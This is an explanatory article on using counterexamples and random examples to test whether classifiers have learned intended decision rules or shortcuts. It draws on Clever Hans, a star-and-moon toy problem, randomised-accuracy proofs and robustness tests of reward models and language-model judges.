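# Counterexamples and random examples as tests of whether a classifier has learned the intended decision rule

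## Why ordinary test accuracy cannot show which rule a classifier uses

Researchers use counterexamples and random examples, two kinds of altered test input that go by various names, to find out what a classifier has learned. A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. It might classify a photograph as "cow" or "camel", or a news article as "real" or "fake". The correct category for an input is called its label. Most classifiers are now neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable parameters rather than on rules written by hand. Developers collect inputs that already have labels, called training data, and run a procedure that adjusts the parameters until the network's outputs match those labels.

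A trained classifier implements a decision rule, which is a mapping from inputs to labels. Developers usually have an intended rule in mind, such as "classify by shape", but they cannot tell from the parameters whether the classifier follows it. Any rule must use features, which are parts or properties of the input. Salient features are those that people think determine the label, and irrelevant features are those that people think should not affect it. In a photograph of a cow in a pasture, the cow is salient and the pasture is irrelevant, though people do not always agree on which features are salient.

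Developers usually check a classifier on a test set, a random part of the data that they set aside before training. The share of the test set that the classifier labels correctly is its standard accuracy. They compare this with chance accuracy, the score expected from answers that carry no information about the label, which is one half for two equally common classes and one tenth for ten. A standard accuracy far above chance shows that the classifier has learned something that correlates with the label, but not what it has learned.

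A classifier can score almost perfectly on a test set without learning the intended rule. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, examined a collection of about 45,000 news articles that researchers often use to train fake-news detectors. The real articles all came from a single newswire, and the fake ones came from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. Simple classifiers that weigh words and word pairs scored above 0.99 on F1, a measure that combines false alarms and misses and has a maximum of 1. Verma then trained a classifier on only the subject field attached to each article, and it scored a perfect 1.000 because the real and fake articles had no subject heading in common. Removing the subject field, the newswire's name and thousands of duplicate articles lowered the word-based score only to 0.98, because house style still revealed the source. On a separate collection of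 short political claims, the same word-based approach ranked false claims above true ones hardly more often than chance. Part of that drop may come from the change of format, since short claims look little like newswire copy, but this caveat doesn't apply to the subject-field result.

A subject heading like this is a spurious cue, an irrelevant feature that predicts the label in the training data. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on spurious cues and still succeeds on ordinary test data.

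### Stars and moons

Listing all the rules that a classifier might have learned is hard with real data. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, built a toy problem small enough that the rules could be listed. They drew 4,000 images, each 200 pixels square, half with a white star and half with a white moon. The stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left quarter of the image, and the moons in the top left or bottom right. The task was to tell stars from moons.

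At least three rules separate the stars from the moons. A classifier can go by shape, as people do, or count white pixels, because the moons are smaller than the stars. It can also go by the object's location and ignore its appearance. The location rule is not especially simple. A classifier has to combine both coordinates to use it, because the left half of the image holds as many stars as moons, and so does the top half.

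Geirhos and colleagues trained a fully connected network on these images. Each first-layer unit in such a network has a separate weight for every pixel position, so the network can easily use location. It classified all the training images correctly and also did well on new images drawn the same way. The researchers then made 2,000 test images in which the stars and moons could appear anywhere, and accuracy fell to 51.0%.

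That number fits a location rule closely. A star placed at random lands in one of the old star quarters half the time, so a classifier that goes by location will be right on about half the images. A network that had learned the shapes but was confused by unfamiliar placements should have scored near 75%, because it would have kept its accuracy on the half of the images where the object landed in a familiar quarter and guessed on the others.

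A second network, a convolutional one, scored 100% on both the training images and the relocated ones. Convolutional networks slide the same small filters across the whole image, and this one then averaged the filters' responses over all positions, which discards most of the information about where an object is. The network avoided the location shortcut because of this design, not because of its training data. *Shortcuts*, a popular account of the work by Geirhos and two of his co-authors in The Gradient, explains that shape and location are both valid solutions under the training setup, so there was no reason to expect a network to learn the one that people prefer.

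### Four nested sets of rules

Geirhos and colleagues use the example to sort decision rules into nested sets. The outermost set contains every possible rule, including useless ones such as "answer 'star' whenever the image contains a white pixel", which labels every moon a star. The next set contains the rules that fit the training data. Some of these overfit, meaning they depend on peculiarities of the training images and fail on new images, even ones of the same kind. The third set contains only the rules that also pass a test set drawn from the same distribution as the training data. Shape, pixel count and location are all in this set. The intended rule, shape, is also in the innermost set, while pixel count and location are shortcuts.

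Ordinary testing eliminates the overfitting rules, but it cannot show whether a classifier uses the rule "star-shaped" or the rule "top right or bottom left". The test images come from the same distribution as the training images, so stars appear in only two of the four quarters. The two rules therefore give the same answer on every possible test image. Since a test score depends only on a classifier's answers and the labels, both rules get the same score, however large the test set is.

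Training has the same limitation, because the training procedure also uses only images on which the rules agree. Something else must determine which rule the network learns. In the toy example it was the network's architecture, but it can be something more arbitrary. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained sets of networks that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the starting parameters and other chance elements of training. The networks scored about equally well on ordinary test data but behaved differently on tests designed to probe particular features. They call this underspecification, meaning that the data and the procedure don't determine which of many equally good rules a network learns, so developers get one without having chosen it.

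Outside toy problems, the cue and the label rarely go together perfectly. Most cows stand on grass, but a few stand on beaches, and a grass detector and a cow detector give different answers on the beach photographs. A large enough test set will contain some of these, but standard accuracy weights them by how common they are. If the cue misleads on one image in fifty, a classifier that follows it loses two percentage points and still looks excellent. Delzer and Bender (2026) note in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that current test sets often carry the same spurious correlations as the training data, so a classifier that recognises horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the picture can keep a high score throughout development and fail only once someone uses it elsewhere.

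A classifier that uses a shortcut can also score higher on an ordinary test than one that uses the intended rule. D'Amour and colleagues discuss a classifier for skin lesions that relied heavily on ink marks, which doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things about the patient that the photograph does not show. If so, the most accurate rule on that data has to use the ink, and a classifier that looked only at the lesion, as its designers wished, would score lower. But the ink would be missing in actual use, when the classifier is supposed to help make the judgement that the ink records.

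### The horse that could not count

Psychologists encountered this problem long before neural networks existed. In 1904 Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher in Berlin, was exhibiting a horse called Hans that answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. Horse trainers and thousands of spectators watched for months and saw no signal. Strangers got correct answers when von Osten was away. That September a group of thirteen men, including the psychologist Carl Stumpf and a circus manager, reported finding no trickery. All these trials varied the questions and some varied the questioner, but the questioner nearly always knew the answer.

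In *Clever Hans* (1911, translated from the German edition of 1907), Stumpf's co-worker Oskar Pfungst describes comparing trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which nobody present did. When the horse was shown number cards that no one else could see, it tapped the right number in 8% of 49 trials. When the questioner knew the number, it was right in 98% of 42 trials. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that neither man knew the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right, compared with 29 of 31 when the men repeated the problems knowing the answers.

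The cue turned out to be visual. Wearing large blinders, Hans answered 6% of questions correctly when he could not see the questioner and 89% when he could. He wore the blinders both times, so their discomfort cannot explain the difference. Pfungst eventually saw that people bent forward slightly after asking a question. When the taps reached the number they expected, they unknowingly jerked their heads up a little, and this movement was Hans's cue to stop.

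Pfungst then used the cue to get a wrong answer. He asked for the sum of 3 and 4 and held still until the count reached 14, and Hans tapped 14. Hans also answered as well as before when Pfungst neither spoke the question nor thought it. Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer and succeeded when there was no question, which is the reverse of what a horse that could add would have done.

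Beran (2012), in *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?*, complains that studies of animal thinking are still published in which the experimenter knows the right choice and watches the animal make it. Machine learning researchers have named the whole problem after the horse, Clever Hans, and some of their tests closely resemble Pfungst's. In a recent example from robotics, *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) tests robot models that take instructions in ordinary language and whose training data pair each task with an irrelevant visual cue. The tests combine each cue with an instruction for a different task and count how often the robot attempts the task that goes with the cue, much as Hans tapped 14 for 3 plus 4.

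Researchers have also tested classifiers by removing the part of the input that should matter, much as Pfungst left out the question. Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise?*, took five collections of speech recordings used in research on conditions such as depression and Parkinson's disease, cut out the speech, and trained classifiers on the remaining silence. On recordings of people with and without dysarthria, a motor disorder of speech, classifiers trained on silence scored an F1 of 0.90 and those trained on full recordings scored 0.87, with one common way of encoding the sound. On one of the Parkinson's collections, silence gave a much lower score than full recordings, 0.46 against 0.74. The dysarthria collection has only fifteen speakers, about three of them in the test set, so its exact figures deserve little weight. Pfungst tested the same horse without the question, whereas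 Jouaiti and Ma trained new models on the silence, a method known as a partial-input baseline. Their result therefore shows that the silence contains a cue a classifier can use, but not whether a model trained on full recordings uses it.

### The two altered test sets

Both of Pfungst's manipulations can be applied to the star and moon images. To make a counterexample, the tester keeps a test image's salient features and label and randomises its irrelevant features. A star, for example, keeps its shape and the label "star" but gets a random position and size on the canvas, so neither its location nor its number of white pixels predicts the label.

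To make a random example, the tester randomises or erases the salient features and keeps everything else, including the original label. For example, the tester could replace a star in the top right corner of an image with a shapeless white blot of the same area in the same place, and keep the label "star". No person could justify that label by looking at the blot, because only its position or size points to it. This is erasing, which replaces the salient features with content that belongs to no class. The tester could also shuffle the shapes, giving each object the outline of one drawn at random from the other images, scaled to the original object's area.

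A classifier that uses shape should keep its accuracy on the counterexamples and fall to chance on the random examples. A classifier that uses location should show the opposite pattern.

Geirhos and colleagues randomised only the location of the stars and moons, and their convolutional network scored 100% on the relocated images. This rules out location as its cue, but not size. The stars were still bigger than the moons, so a network that counted white pixels would also have scored 100%. Counterexamples that vary size along with location would expose such a network, and so would the blots, because the network would still call the large ones stars.

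## The two test sets and what the intended rule predicts for each

Once "randomise" is defined precisely, both predictions for a classifier that uses only the salient features can be proved briefly. The definition also shows when the two tests give separate information and when one repeats the other.

Let S be the salient part of an input, I the irrelevant part and Y the label. The classifier f returns the answer f(S, I). Its standard accuracy, A, is the probability that f(S, I) = Y on an ordinary test example.

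### Randomised accuracy

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines a classifier's randomised accuracy for a part of the input. The tester replaces that part of an ordinary example with the same part of another example, drawn independently, and keeps the rest of the original and its label. The randomised accuracy for that part is the classifier's accuracy on examples made this way. The part can be any subset of the numbers that make up an input, whether or not people consider it salient.

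Randomising I gives counterexamples, and randomising S gives random examples. If S′ and I′ are parts of an independently drawn example, then:

Counterexample accuracy: C = P(f(S, I′) = Y)

Random-example accuracy: R = P(f(S′, I) = Y)

The new part is drawn from its marginal distribution, which is its distribution over all the data regardless of label. Shuffling the backgrounds among all the photographs does this. If 60% of the photographs show grass, about 60% of the counterexamples will too, but grass will be as common behind camels as behind cows.

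For a classifier that uses I, the score depends on which distribution the tester draws from. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, pasted objects onto backgrounds from photographs of other classes and ranked the pairs by how dissimilar the two classes were. All 35 models they tested did worse as dissimilarity grew, and their scores fell by roughly 9 to 19 percentage points from the most similar pairs to the least similar. A tester who chose only incongruous backgrounds would therefore report a lower counterexample accuracy than one who drew from the marginal distribution.

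Statisticians use the same operation to measure how much a model depends on a variable. In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) compute a "switched" loss, which is the model's average error after one variable's values are swapped between examples. Unlike a partial-input baseline, this method keeps the trained model fixed and changes only its inputs.

### Proofs of the two predictions

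Suppose the classifier uses only S. Its answer is then some function g(S), whatever I may be. Replacing I changes neither S nor Y, so their joint distribution stays the same and

C = P(g(S) = Y) = A.

Such a classifier gives the same answer for each image before and after the background changes, so on any test set its counterexample accuracy exactly equals its standard accuracy, with no difference due to sampling error.

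On random examples the same classifier answers g(S′). Since S′ comes from an unrelated example, this answer is independent of Y, and the probability that both equal a particular label y is the product of their separate probabilities. Adding over the labels gives

R = Σ P(g(S′) = y) × P(Y = y).

With k equally common classes, every P(Y = y) is 1/k. The answer probabilities add up to 1, so R = 1/k even if the classifier gives one answer much more often than the others.

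That preference affects accuracy when the classes are unequal. If 90% of the articles in a test set are real news, a classifier that answers "real" on 90% of random examples, without any information about the label, scores 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and one that always answers "real" scores 0.90. Answers that are independent of the label can't score higher than the share of the most common class, which *Perceptual Score* (Gat, Schwartz and Schwing, 2021) uses as its reference. Balancing the classes in the test set avoids this problem.

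In an experiment with tweets, the results were close to both predicted values. *SHAPE* (Hu, Li and Zhou, 2022) trained networks to classify tweets as positive, negative or neutral from the text and an attached image. The images were often unrelated to the sentiment. One network had a standard accuracy of 95.0%. Shuffling the images left this almost unchanged, while shuffling the texts reduced it to 33%, which is chance for three equally common classes.

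### The same composites with different labels

Shuffling S and shuffling I produce the same inputs. Each joins the salient part of one example to the irrelevant part of another, such as a cow from one photograph and the desert from a photograph of a camel. This composite is labeled "cow" when used as a counterexample and "camel" when used as a random example. A tester could build one set of composites, run the classifier on it once, and score the answers against both sets of labels.

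With two equally common classes, half the composites take both parts from the same class. These are matched composites, such as a cow on the background of another cow photograph. The two labels agree on them, so an answer is right for both tests or wrong for both. The other half are conflicts, and on a conflict any answer must be right for exactly one of the tests. Let M be the accuracy on matched composites and a the share of conflicts in which the classifier gives the label of S. Then:

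C = ½M + ½a

R = ½M + ½(1 − a)

C + R = M + ½

One further assumption connects M to standard accuracy: S and I must be independent given the label. This means that among cow photographs, knowing which cow is in the picture tells nothing about the background. Swapping backgrounds within a class then produces inputs with the same distribution as the original photographs, so M = A and

C + R = A + ½.

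For example, a classifier with a standard accuracy of 0.96 that follows S in 80% of conflicts has a counterexample accuracy of 0.48 + 0.40 = 0.88 and a random-example accuracy of 0.48 + 0.10 = 0.58. These two scores sum to 1.46, consistent with the identity. Under these conditions, the random-example score adds no information, because anyone who knows the 0.96 and the 0.88 can calculate it.

The star and moon images meet the conditions closely enough to apply the identity. The fully connected network scored 51.0% when the objects could appear anywhere, so if its standard accuracy was near 100%, it should score about 99% on images whose objects have shuffled shapes but keep their places and labels. The identity also fits measured accuracies. Networks that Shah and colleagues trained on artificial data with independent features scored 0.940 on ordinary data and 0.941 and 0.498 on the two randomised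 versions. The two randomised scores sum to 1.439, close to the predicted 1.440.

The independence assumption often fails for real photographs. Dairy cows tend to stand near barns and longhorns on open range, so even a swap between two cow photographs can produce an unusual picture. C + R = M + ½ still holds for two balanced classes, but M may be lower than A, so the tester has to measure M.

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) built matched composites for this kind of comparison. They sorted photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, into nine broad classes such as dog, bird and vehicle, then cut out the objects and pasted them onto other backgrounds. A network that scored 96.3% on the originals scored 89.9% when the new background came from the same class and 75.6% when it came from a random class. The first drop could come from rough edges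 left by the cutting or from broken links between particular objects and their settings, but not from losing the background's class signal, because the new backgrounds still pointed to the right class. The remaining 14.3 points are therefore a better measure of how much that signal matters than the full drop of 20.7.

### Third answers

With more than two classes, a classifier can respond to a conflict with a label that belongs to neither part. Shown a cow in a desert, it might answer "horse". Let b be the share of conflicts in which it gives the label of I. For k equally common classes, a fraction 1/k of the composites are matched, and

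C = M/k + (1 − 1/k)a

R = M/k + (1 − 1/k)b

Now a and b need not add up to 1, so C no longer determines R. Suppose there are ten classes, M is 0.96 and the classifier again follows S in 80% of conflicts. Its counterexample accuracy is 0.816. If all the other conflicts go to the background's class, R is 0.276, well above the chance level of 0.10. If none do, R is 0.096. The high value would mean that the background supplies the wrong answers, while the low value would suggest that the composites confuse the classifier in some other way. The random examples are needed to distinguish these cases, because counterexample accuracy is the same in both.

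Networks often give a third answer. Each image in one widely used test set combines the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. A standard network in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) gave either the shape's label or the texture's on only 65.8% of these images. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) let a range of convolutional networks choose among all the labels they had learned, not only the classes used to make the images. On average, the networks gave the shape's label on 4% of the images and the texture's on 21%, so about three quarters of their answers matched neither.

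Researchers often summarise such results by the ratio of shape answers to shape and texture answers combined, which leaves out answers that match neither. As Kim and colleagues point out, a model that gives 8% shape answers and 2% texture answers gets the same ratio as one that gives 80% and 20%. The ratio can also rise while the share of shape answers falls. In *Signal Strength and Noise*, removing the texture outside the object's outline gave a shape ratio of 66.3%, and shrinking the object to a quarter of its size raised this to 89.1%. But multiplying each ratio by the share of images that got either label shows that shape answers fell from about 44% of all images to 38%.

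### Erasing the salient part

If the tester erases S instead of shuffling it, the prediction for the intended rule is the same. A classifier that uses only S receives the same blank for every example, so it always gives the same answer, which is right for 1/k of the examples when the classes are balanced. If the tester replaces S with filler that varies, such as random noise, the earlier proof applies as long as the filler is independent of the label.

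However, the two-class identity no longer applies, because an erased input is not a composite of two natural parts. A classifier's answers to cows in deserts don't determine its answer to an empty desert, so erasing can add information even with only two classes.

Suppose a classifier goes by shape if there is one and otherwise by background. It always identifies the shape correctly, and the background predicts the label 90% of the time. Its standard and counterexample accuracy are both 100%. When the tester shuffles S, every input still contains an animal, so the classifier goes by that animal, ignores the background and scores 50%. By both shuffled tests, it follows the intended rule perfectly. When the tester erases S, the classifier goes by the background and scores 90%.

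Both results are valid, because shuffling shows which part the classifier follows when both are present, while erasing shows what it does when S is missing. Whether falling back on the background is a fault depends on how the classifier will be used. Xiao and colleagues note that people also rely on the setting when an object is blurred or partly hidden, but a developer may prefer a classifier that gives no confident answer when shown an empty field.

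The network that scored 75.6% on random backgrounds appears to have a partial fallback of this kind. Xiao and colleagues also tested it with the object removed and the gap filled with strips of background, and it still gave the original label on 43.6% of images, where chance is 11.1%. On the composites, its answer matched the background's label at most about 33.3% of the time. That figure adds the matched composites it got right (89.9% of a ninth, or 10.0% of all composites) to the conflicts on which it did not give the object's label (23.3%), and assumes that it gave the background's label on all of those conflicts. The background therefore had more influence once the object was gone, though some of the difference may arise because a pasted object also covers part of the new background.

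Classifiers can score far above chance on erased inputs in larger problems too. Bersch and colleagues removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs and filled the gaps with plausible scenery. Six models still predicted the missing object's class, out of 1,000 classes, correctly 13.3% of the time on average.

Conflict tests and erasure tests have also led researchers to opposite conclusions about shape and texture. The conflict tests had suggested that convolutional networks rely mainly on texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, instead weakened one kind of feature at a time. A standard network kept 80% of its original accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they destroyed local shape by cutting each image into a six-by-six grid and rearranging the pieces. They conclude that such networks depend mostly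 on local shape. The two findings are compatible, because a network can follow texture when it conflicts with shape and still do well without it. But by their own measure, a nearly identical smoothing filter left about half the texture in place, so the 80% probably overstates how accurate the network would be with no texture at all.

### The four outcomes

In the table below, "high" means close to standard accuracy and "low" means close to chance. The table applies when classes are balanced and standard accuracy is well above chance. Many real classifiers, such as the one with scores of 0.88 and 0.58, fall between these extremes.

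| Counterexamples | Random examples | Rules compatible with the result | Possible with two classes, shuffling, and S and I independent given the label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | The intended rule; another rule that uses only S; "shape if present, otherwise background", if the tester shuffled S | Yes |
| Low | High | A shortcut that uses I and ignores S | Yes |
| High | High | "Shape if present, otherwise background", if the tester erased S and the background predicts the label well | No |
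| Low | Low | A rule that needs S and I to fit together; a shortcut that works only when some object is present, if the tester erased S; confusion caused by the altered inputs | No |

The identity rules out the last two rows because the accuracies must add up to A + ½. If A is 0.96, the sum must be 1.46, but two high scores would add up to about 1.92 and two low ones to about 1.00. With more classes, both scores can be low because the classifier can give an answer that matches neither label. Under shuffling, they still cannot both be high, because a classifier cannot give both labels to a conflict. If M is above one half, C and R cannot both reach M, however many classes there are.

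Natural language inference gives an example of two low scores. In this task, a classifier reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. One of Hu and colleagues' networks had a standard accuracy of 84.9%. Shuffling the premises reduced it to about 44%, and shuffling the hypotheses reduced it to 33%, which is chance. Swapping either sentence between pairs with the same label also reduced accuracy to about 44%. Two pairs may both have the label "contradiction", but the premise of one rarely contradicts the hypothesis of the other. Here S and I are far from independent given the label, and M is far below A. This is a good sign for this task, because the correct label depends on how the two sentences relate. The same pattern in an object classifier would mean that it needs the object and the background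 to match.

### Why the converse is weaker

The proofs show that if a classifier uses only S, then C = A and R = 1/k. A clear departure from either value therefore refutes the claim that it uses only S. But a classifier can produce both values and still use I.

Suppose a classifier distinguishes cows from camels correctly by shape, but gives the opposite answer in harsh light. Harsh light occurs in 10% of the photographs of each animal, so standard accuracy is 90%. Randomising the background, including the light, changes which photographs have harsh light but not how common it is, so counterexample accuracy is also 90%. Random-example accuracy is 50%. Both tests give exactly the predicted result, yet the classifier changes its answer on 18% of the photographs when the background changes. Half of these changes make a right answer wrong and half make a wrong answer right, so accuracy stays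 the same.

This happens because light carries no information about the label, which makes it an irrelevant feature but not a spurious cue. Average accuracy is mainly sensitive to features that do carry such information. Effects can also partly cancel in real data. In Bersch and colleagues' composites, accuracy fell overall as the object became less like the background's original class, but for a minority of backgrounds it rose. An average over all backgrounds hides that difference.

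Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, set a stricter requirement, that changing a feature alone never changes the classifier's answer, except in cases with probability zero. They call this counterfactual invariance to the feature, and show that agreement between the overall distributions of answers is necessary for it but not sufficient. Equal accuracies are even weaker evidence. With ordinary data, researchers can check only the distributions, because they never see the same cow on two backgrounds. A tester who builds counterexamples has such pairs and can count how often the answer changes. The count is zero for a classifier that uses only S, and would be clearly above zero for the one misled by harsh light.

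A classifier can make some use of I even when its answers don't change. Most classifiers compute a numerical score for each class and choose the class with the highest score. A new background might lower the score for "cow" from 0.99 to 0.55 without changing the answer, but a slightly more misleading background would then change it. Shah and colleagues therefore look at scores as well as accuracy. They require the distribution of scores to stay essentially the same when the tester randomises the part the classifier supposedly ignores. When the tester randomises the other part, the scores should look like the original scores shuffled at random between the two classes. Comparing scores pair by pair is stricter still, because two distributions can match even when many individual scores have changed.

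When there are many classes, a classifier can also score at chance on random examples while still using the background, because its wrong answers can depend on it. When Bersch and colleagues' models failed to name the missing object, about a quarter of their answers were among the 25 classes, out of 1,000, most similar to the correct one. These answers count as errors even though they depend on what remained in the picture.

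Checking individual answers and scores closes these gaps only for the features that the tester varied. A classifier can pass every check described here and still rely on a cue outside the chosen split or one hidden inside S.

### Sampling error

A test set is finite, so measured accuracy differs somewhat from true accuracy. If the true accuracy is p and the tester uses n independent examples, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a classifier at chance on two balanced classes, 400 examples give a standard error of √(0.25/400) = 0.025. About 95% of such tests will give a score within 1.96 standard errors of 50%, or about 5 percentage points. A score of 54% on random examples is thus no evidence of a shortcut, but the 58% in the earlier example is more than three standard errors above chance. Narrowing the margin to 2 points takes about 2,400 examples. With ten balanced classes and 400 examples,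 the same range is 10% plus or minus about 3 points.

The choice of swaps adds some randomness, because a cow placed on a desert might have been placed on grass instead. Gat and colleagues reduce this by averaging over five draws for each example and repeating the whole calculation five times. Fisher and colleagues average over every possible pair except the original pairings, which would bias the result. For 400 examples that makes 159,600 composites, which aren't independent because each photograph appears in hundreds of them. Using every pair removes the randomness from pairing but not the uncertainty from having only 400 photographs.

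Comparing counterexample accuracy with standard accuracy is more precise if the tester uses the same photographs for both, because only the answers that change then affect the difference. Suppose that on 400 photographs, new backgrounds turn 12 right answers wrong and 4 wrong answers right. Accuracy falls by 2 points, with a standard error of about √16/400, or 1 point. With separate sets of 400 photographs, the standard error would be about 1.5 points at accuracies near 95%, and the same fall would be hard to tell from noise. Even without statistics, a single changed answer proves that the classifier does not use S alone, provided that it always gives the same answer to the same input and the tester left S untouched.

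## How counterexamples are built and scored

To build counterexamples, a tester first guesses which cue the classifier might use. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) tested such a guess on reward models, programs that score a language model's response to a prompt. Developers use these scores to train language models. Testers measure a reward model's accuracy by how often it gives the better of two responses the higher score. In every maths pair in a standard collection, the better response put its final answer in a typeset box, and the worse one put it under the heading "Answer". A reward model could therefore get all of these pairs right from the formatting alone.

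The tester then has to find the cue in each input. A short program can find a box or a heading, but someone has to trace the object's outline in a photograph to find the background.

Next, the tester replaces the cue so that it no longer depends on the label. Wu and colleagues exchanged the two formats, and accuracy could fall from above 95% to 73%. This reverses the cue instead of randomising it, because the format now matches the wrong response on every item. If the tester tossed a coin for each pair, half the pairs would keep their formats, and the two-class formula would give an accuracy of about ½ × 0.95 + ½ × 0.73 = 0.84. Reversing a cue therefore lowers the same classifier's accuracy more than randomising it does.

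Testers can easily leave a link between the cue and the label by accident. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) studied judges, the language models that developers use to evaluate text. They withdrew an earlier version of their test set, partly because it always listed the better candidate first, so a judge that always answered "A" looked perfect. While rebuilding it, they found that their way of assigning instruction wordings to items revealed the correct answers. They now publish the scores of trivial rules, such as "choose the longer candidate", alongside the test set. If a tester has randomised a cue properly, a rule that uses only that cue will score at chance.

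People then check that the label still holds. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid workers to edit pairs of sentences and showed each edited pair to three other workers. The researchers settled disagreements themselves and discarded about 9% of the data. Their edits were meant to change the label, but the same check works for edits that should preserve it. Wu and colleagues reduced the need for checking by making most changes to both responses. Putting quotation marks around a response may make it slightly worse, but if both responses get them, the originally better one should still be better.

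### Accuracy and changed answers

The last step is to compare the classifier's answers before and after the change, measuring both accuracy and the number of answers that changed. In *Labels, Sources and Routes*, Satla and Nagaraj (2026) gave the language model GPT-4o 50 multiple-choice questions, then renamed the options without changing their content or order. The model got 39 right each time, but 11 of its answers changed. Five went from right to wrong, five from wrong to right, and one from one wrong answer to another.

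Not all of these changes need come from the new names, because language models often answer the same input differently. When Satla and Nagaraj repeated the original questions word for word, GPT-4o changed four answers. Testers therefore send each original input twice and subtract:

Excess = share of answers changed by the new cue − share changed by plain repetition

For GPT-4o, this is 22% − 8%, or 14 percentage points.

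The term comes from *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026), which compared seven language-model judges with eight typed decision models. A typed decision model returns a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. The median decision model looked more robust than the median judge released in 2026 on eight of eleven tests when measured by the raw share of changed verdicts, but on only three when measured by the excess. The decision models almost never change a verdict on repetition, so nearly all their changes came from the cues.

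Subtraction cannot make a very noisy classifier's score informative. A judge that chose between two answers by coin toss would agree with itself half the time whether or not the cue changed, so its excess would be zero. Bellibatlu and colleagues draw no conclusions from judges that repeat their own verdicts less than 90% of the time, though they do report those judges' results.

The result also depends on which answer is changed. Lukassen and colleagues added invented citations to one of two answers. The typical decision model's accuracy rose from 66% to 81% when the citation was on the worse answer and fell to 41% when it was on the better one, because the models were avoiding the citation. A tester who put citations only on worse answers would have concluded that they helped, and one who placed them at random would have measured an accuracy of about 61%, only five points below the original.

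### Four ways to replace a cue

Shuffling needs no new material, and the replacements are as varied as the data. However, cutting and pasting can leave visible seams, and some combinations look odd.

Templates, which insert or rearrange fixed text, are easy to use and give the tester exact control, but inserting any text can itself change the verdict. Lukassen and colleagues added sentences giving one of the assistants an identity, such as "female" or "refugee". These changed about 3 verdicts in 100 beyond those that changed when the same input was repeated, and a control sentence calling the assistant a software engineer changed about 4. Without the control, the first result might have been mistaken for prejudice against particular groups. Rules based on grammar can produce more natural changes than fixed sentences. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) replaces words with synonyms and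 reorders parts of sentences in ways that preserve each sentence's truth conditions.

People can make changes that no template covers, but their work is slow and expensive. Kaushik and colleagues paid workers $0.65 for each revision, and each film review took about five minutes to revise. The whole study cost $10,778. Workers also disagree about what to change. When two of them revised the same review, the words they replaced or inserted overlapped by only about a quarter on average, and by less in long reviews.

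In generative editing, another model rewrites the inputs. It can rewrite thousands quickly, but it may change more than the cue. Lukassen and colleagues used answers that an older language model had rewritten in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone. When the better answer had such a tone, a typical decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. The share of this drop that is due to tone is unknown, because nobody has had people judge the rewritten pairs. Both answers in each pair were correct, and the better one was better only because it was clearer and more coherent. An angry rewrite may well have made it less clear, in which case the label is no longer correct. Some rewrites changed almost every language-model judge's verdict and others changed almost none, which would make sense if some of them had damaged the answer.

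| Method | Main cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffling between examples | Locating the cue in every input | Seams and implausible combinations |
| Templates | Writing and checking a few patterns | The inserted text has an effect of its own |
| Human rewriting | Minutes of paid work per input | Editors choose different changes |
| Generative editing | Checking the output | The rewrite changes salient features too |

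### Minimal edits that change the label

Kaushik and colleagues' revised reviews resemble counterexamples but work in reverse, because the salient features and the label change while the rest of the review stays the same. Workers had to switch a film review's opinion from positive to negative, or from negative to positive, without making unnecessary changes. One worker changed a rating of 3 stars to 8 and "worst" to "wildest".

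The researchers trained five classifiers on 1,707 original reviews. Two of them, a support vector machine and a naive Bayes classifier, weigh words regardless of order. The other three are neural networks, two of which, BERT and the ELMo network, build on language models already trained on much larger collections of text. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

| Classifier | Trained on originals, tested on originals | Trained on originals, tested on revised | Trained on both, tested on originals | Trained on both, tested on revised |
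|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 80.0 | 51.0 | 83.7 | 87.3 |
| Naive Bayes | 74.9 | 47.3 | 86.1 | 91.2 |
| Bi-LSTM network | 79.3 | 55.7 | 81.5 | 92.0 |
| ELMo network | 81.9 | 66.7 | 85.0 | 92.0 |
| BERT | 87.4 | 82.2 | 88.5 | 95.1 |

A classifier that used only the unedited words would give the same answer to both versions of a review, so if it got 80% of the originals right, it would get 20% of the revisions right. One that used only the edited words would still get 80%. Kaushik and colleagues compare the support vector machine's 51% to random guessing, but it is about halfway between these two figures. The support vector machine gave heavy weight to words such as "romantic", as a sign of praise, and "horror", as a sign of criticism. Editors left such words alone, so they appear equally often with both labels in the combined training set. Training on twice as many original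 reviews did not have the same effect, and accuracy on the revised reviews reached only 54.3%.

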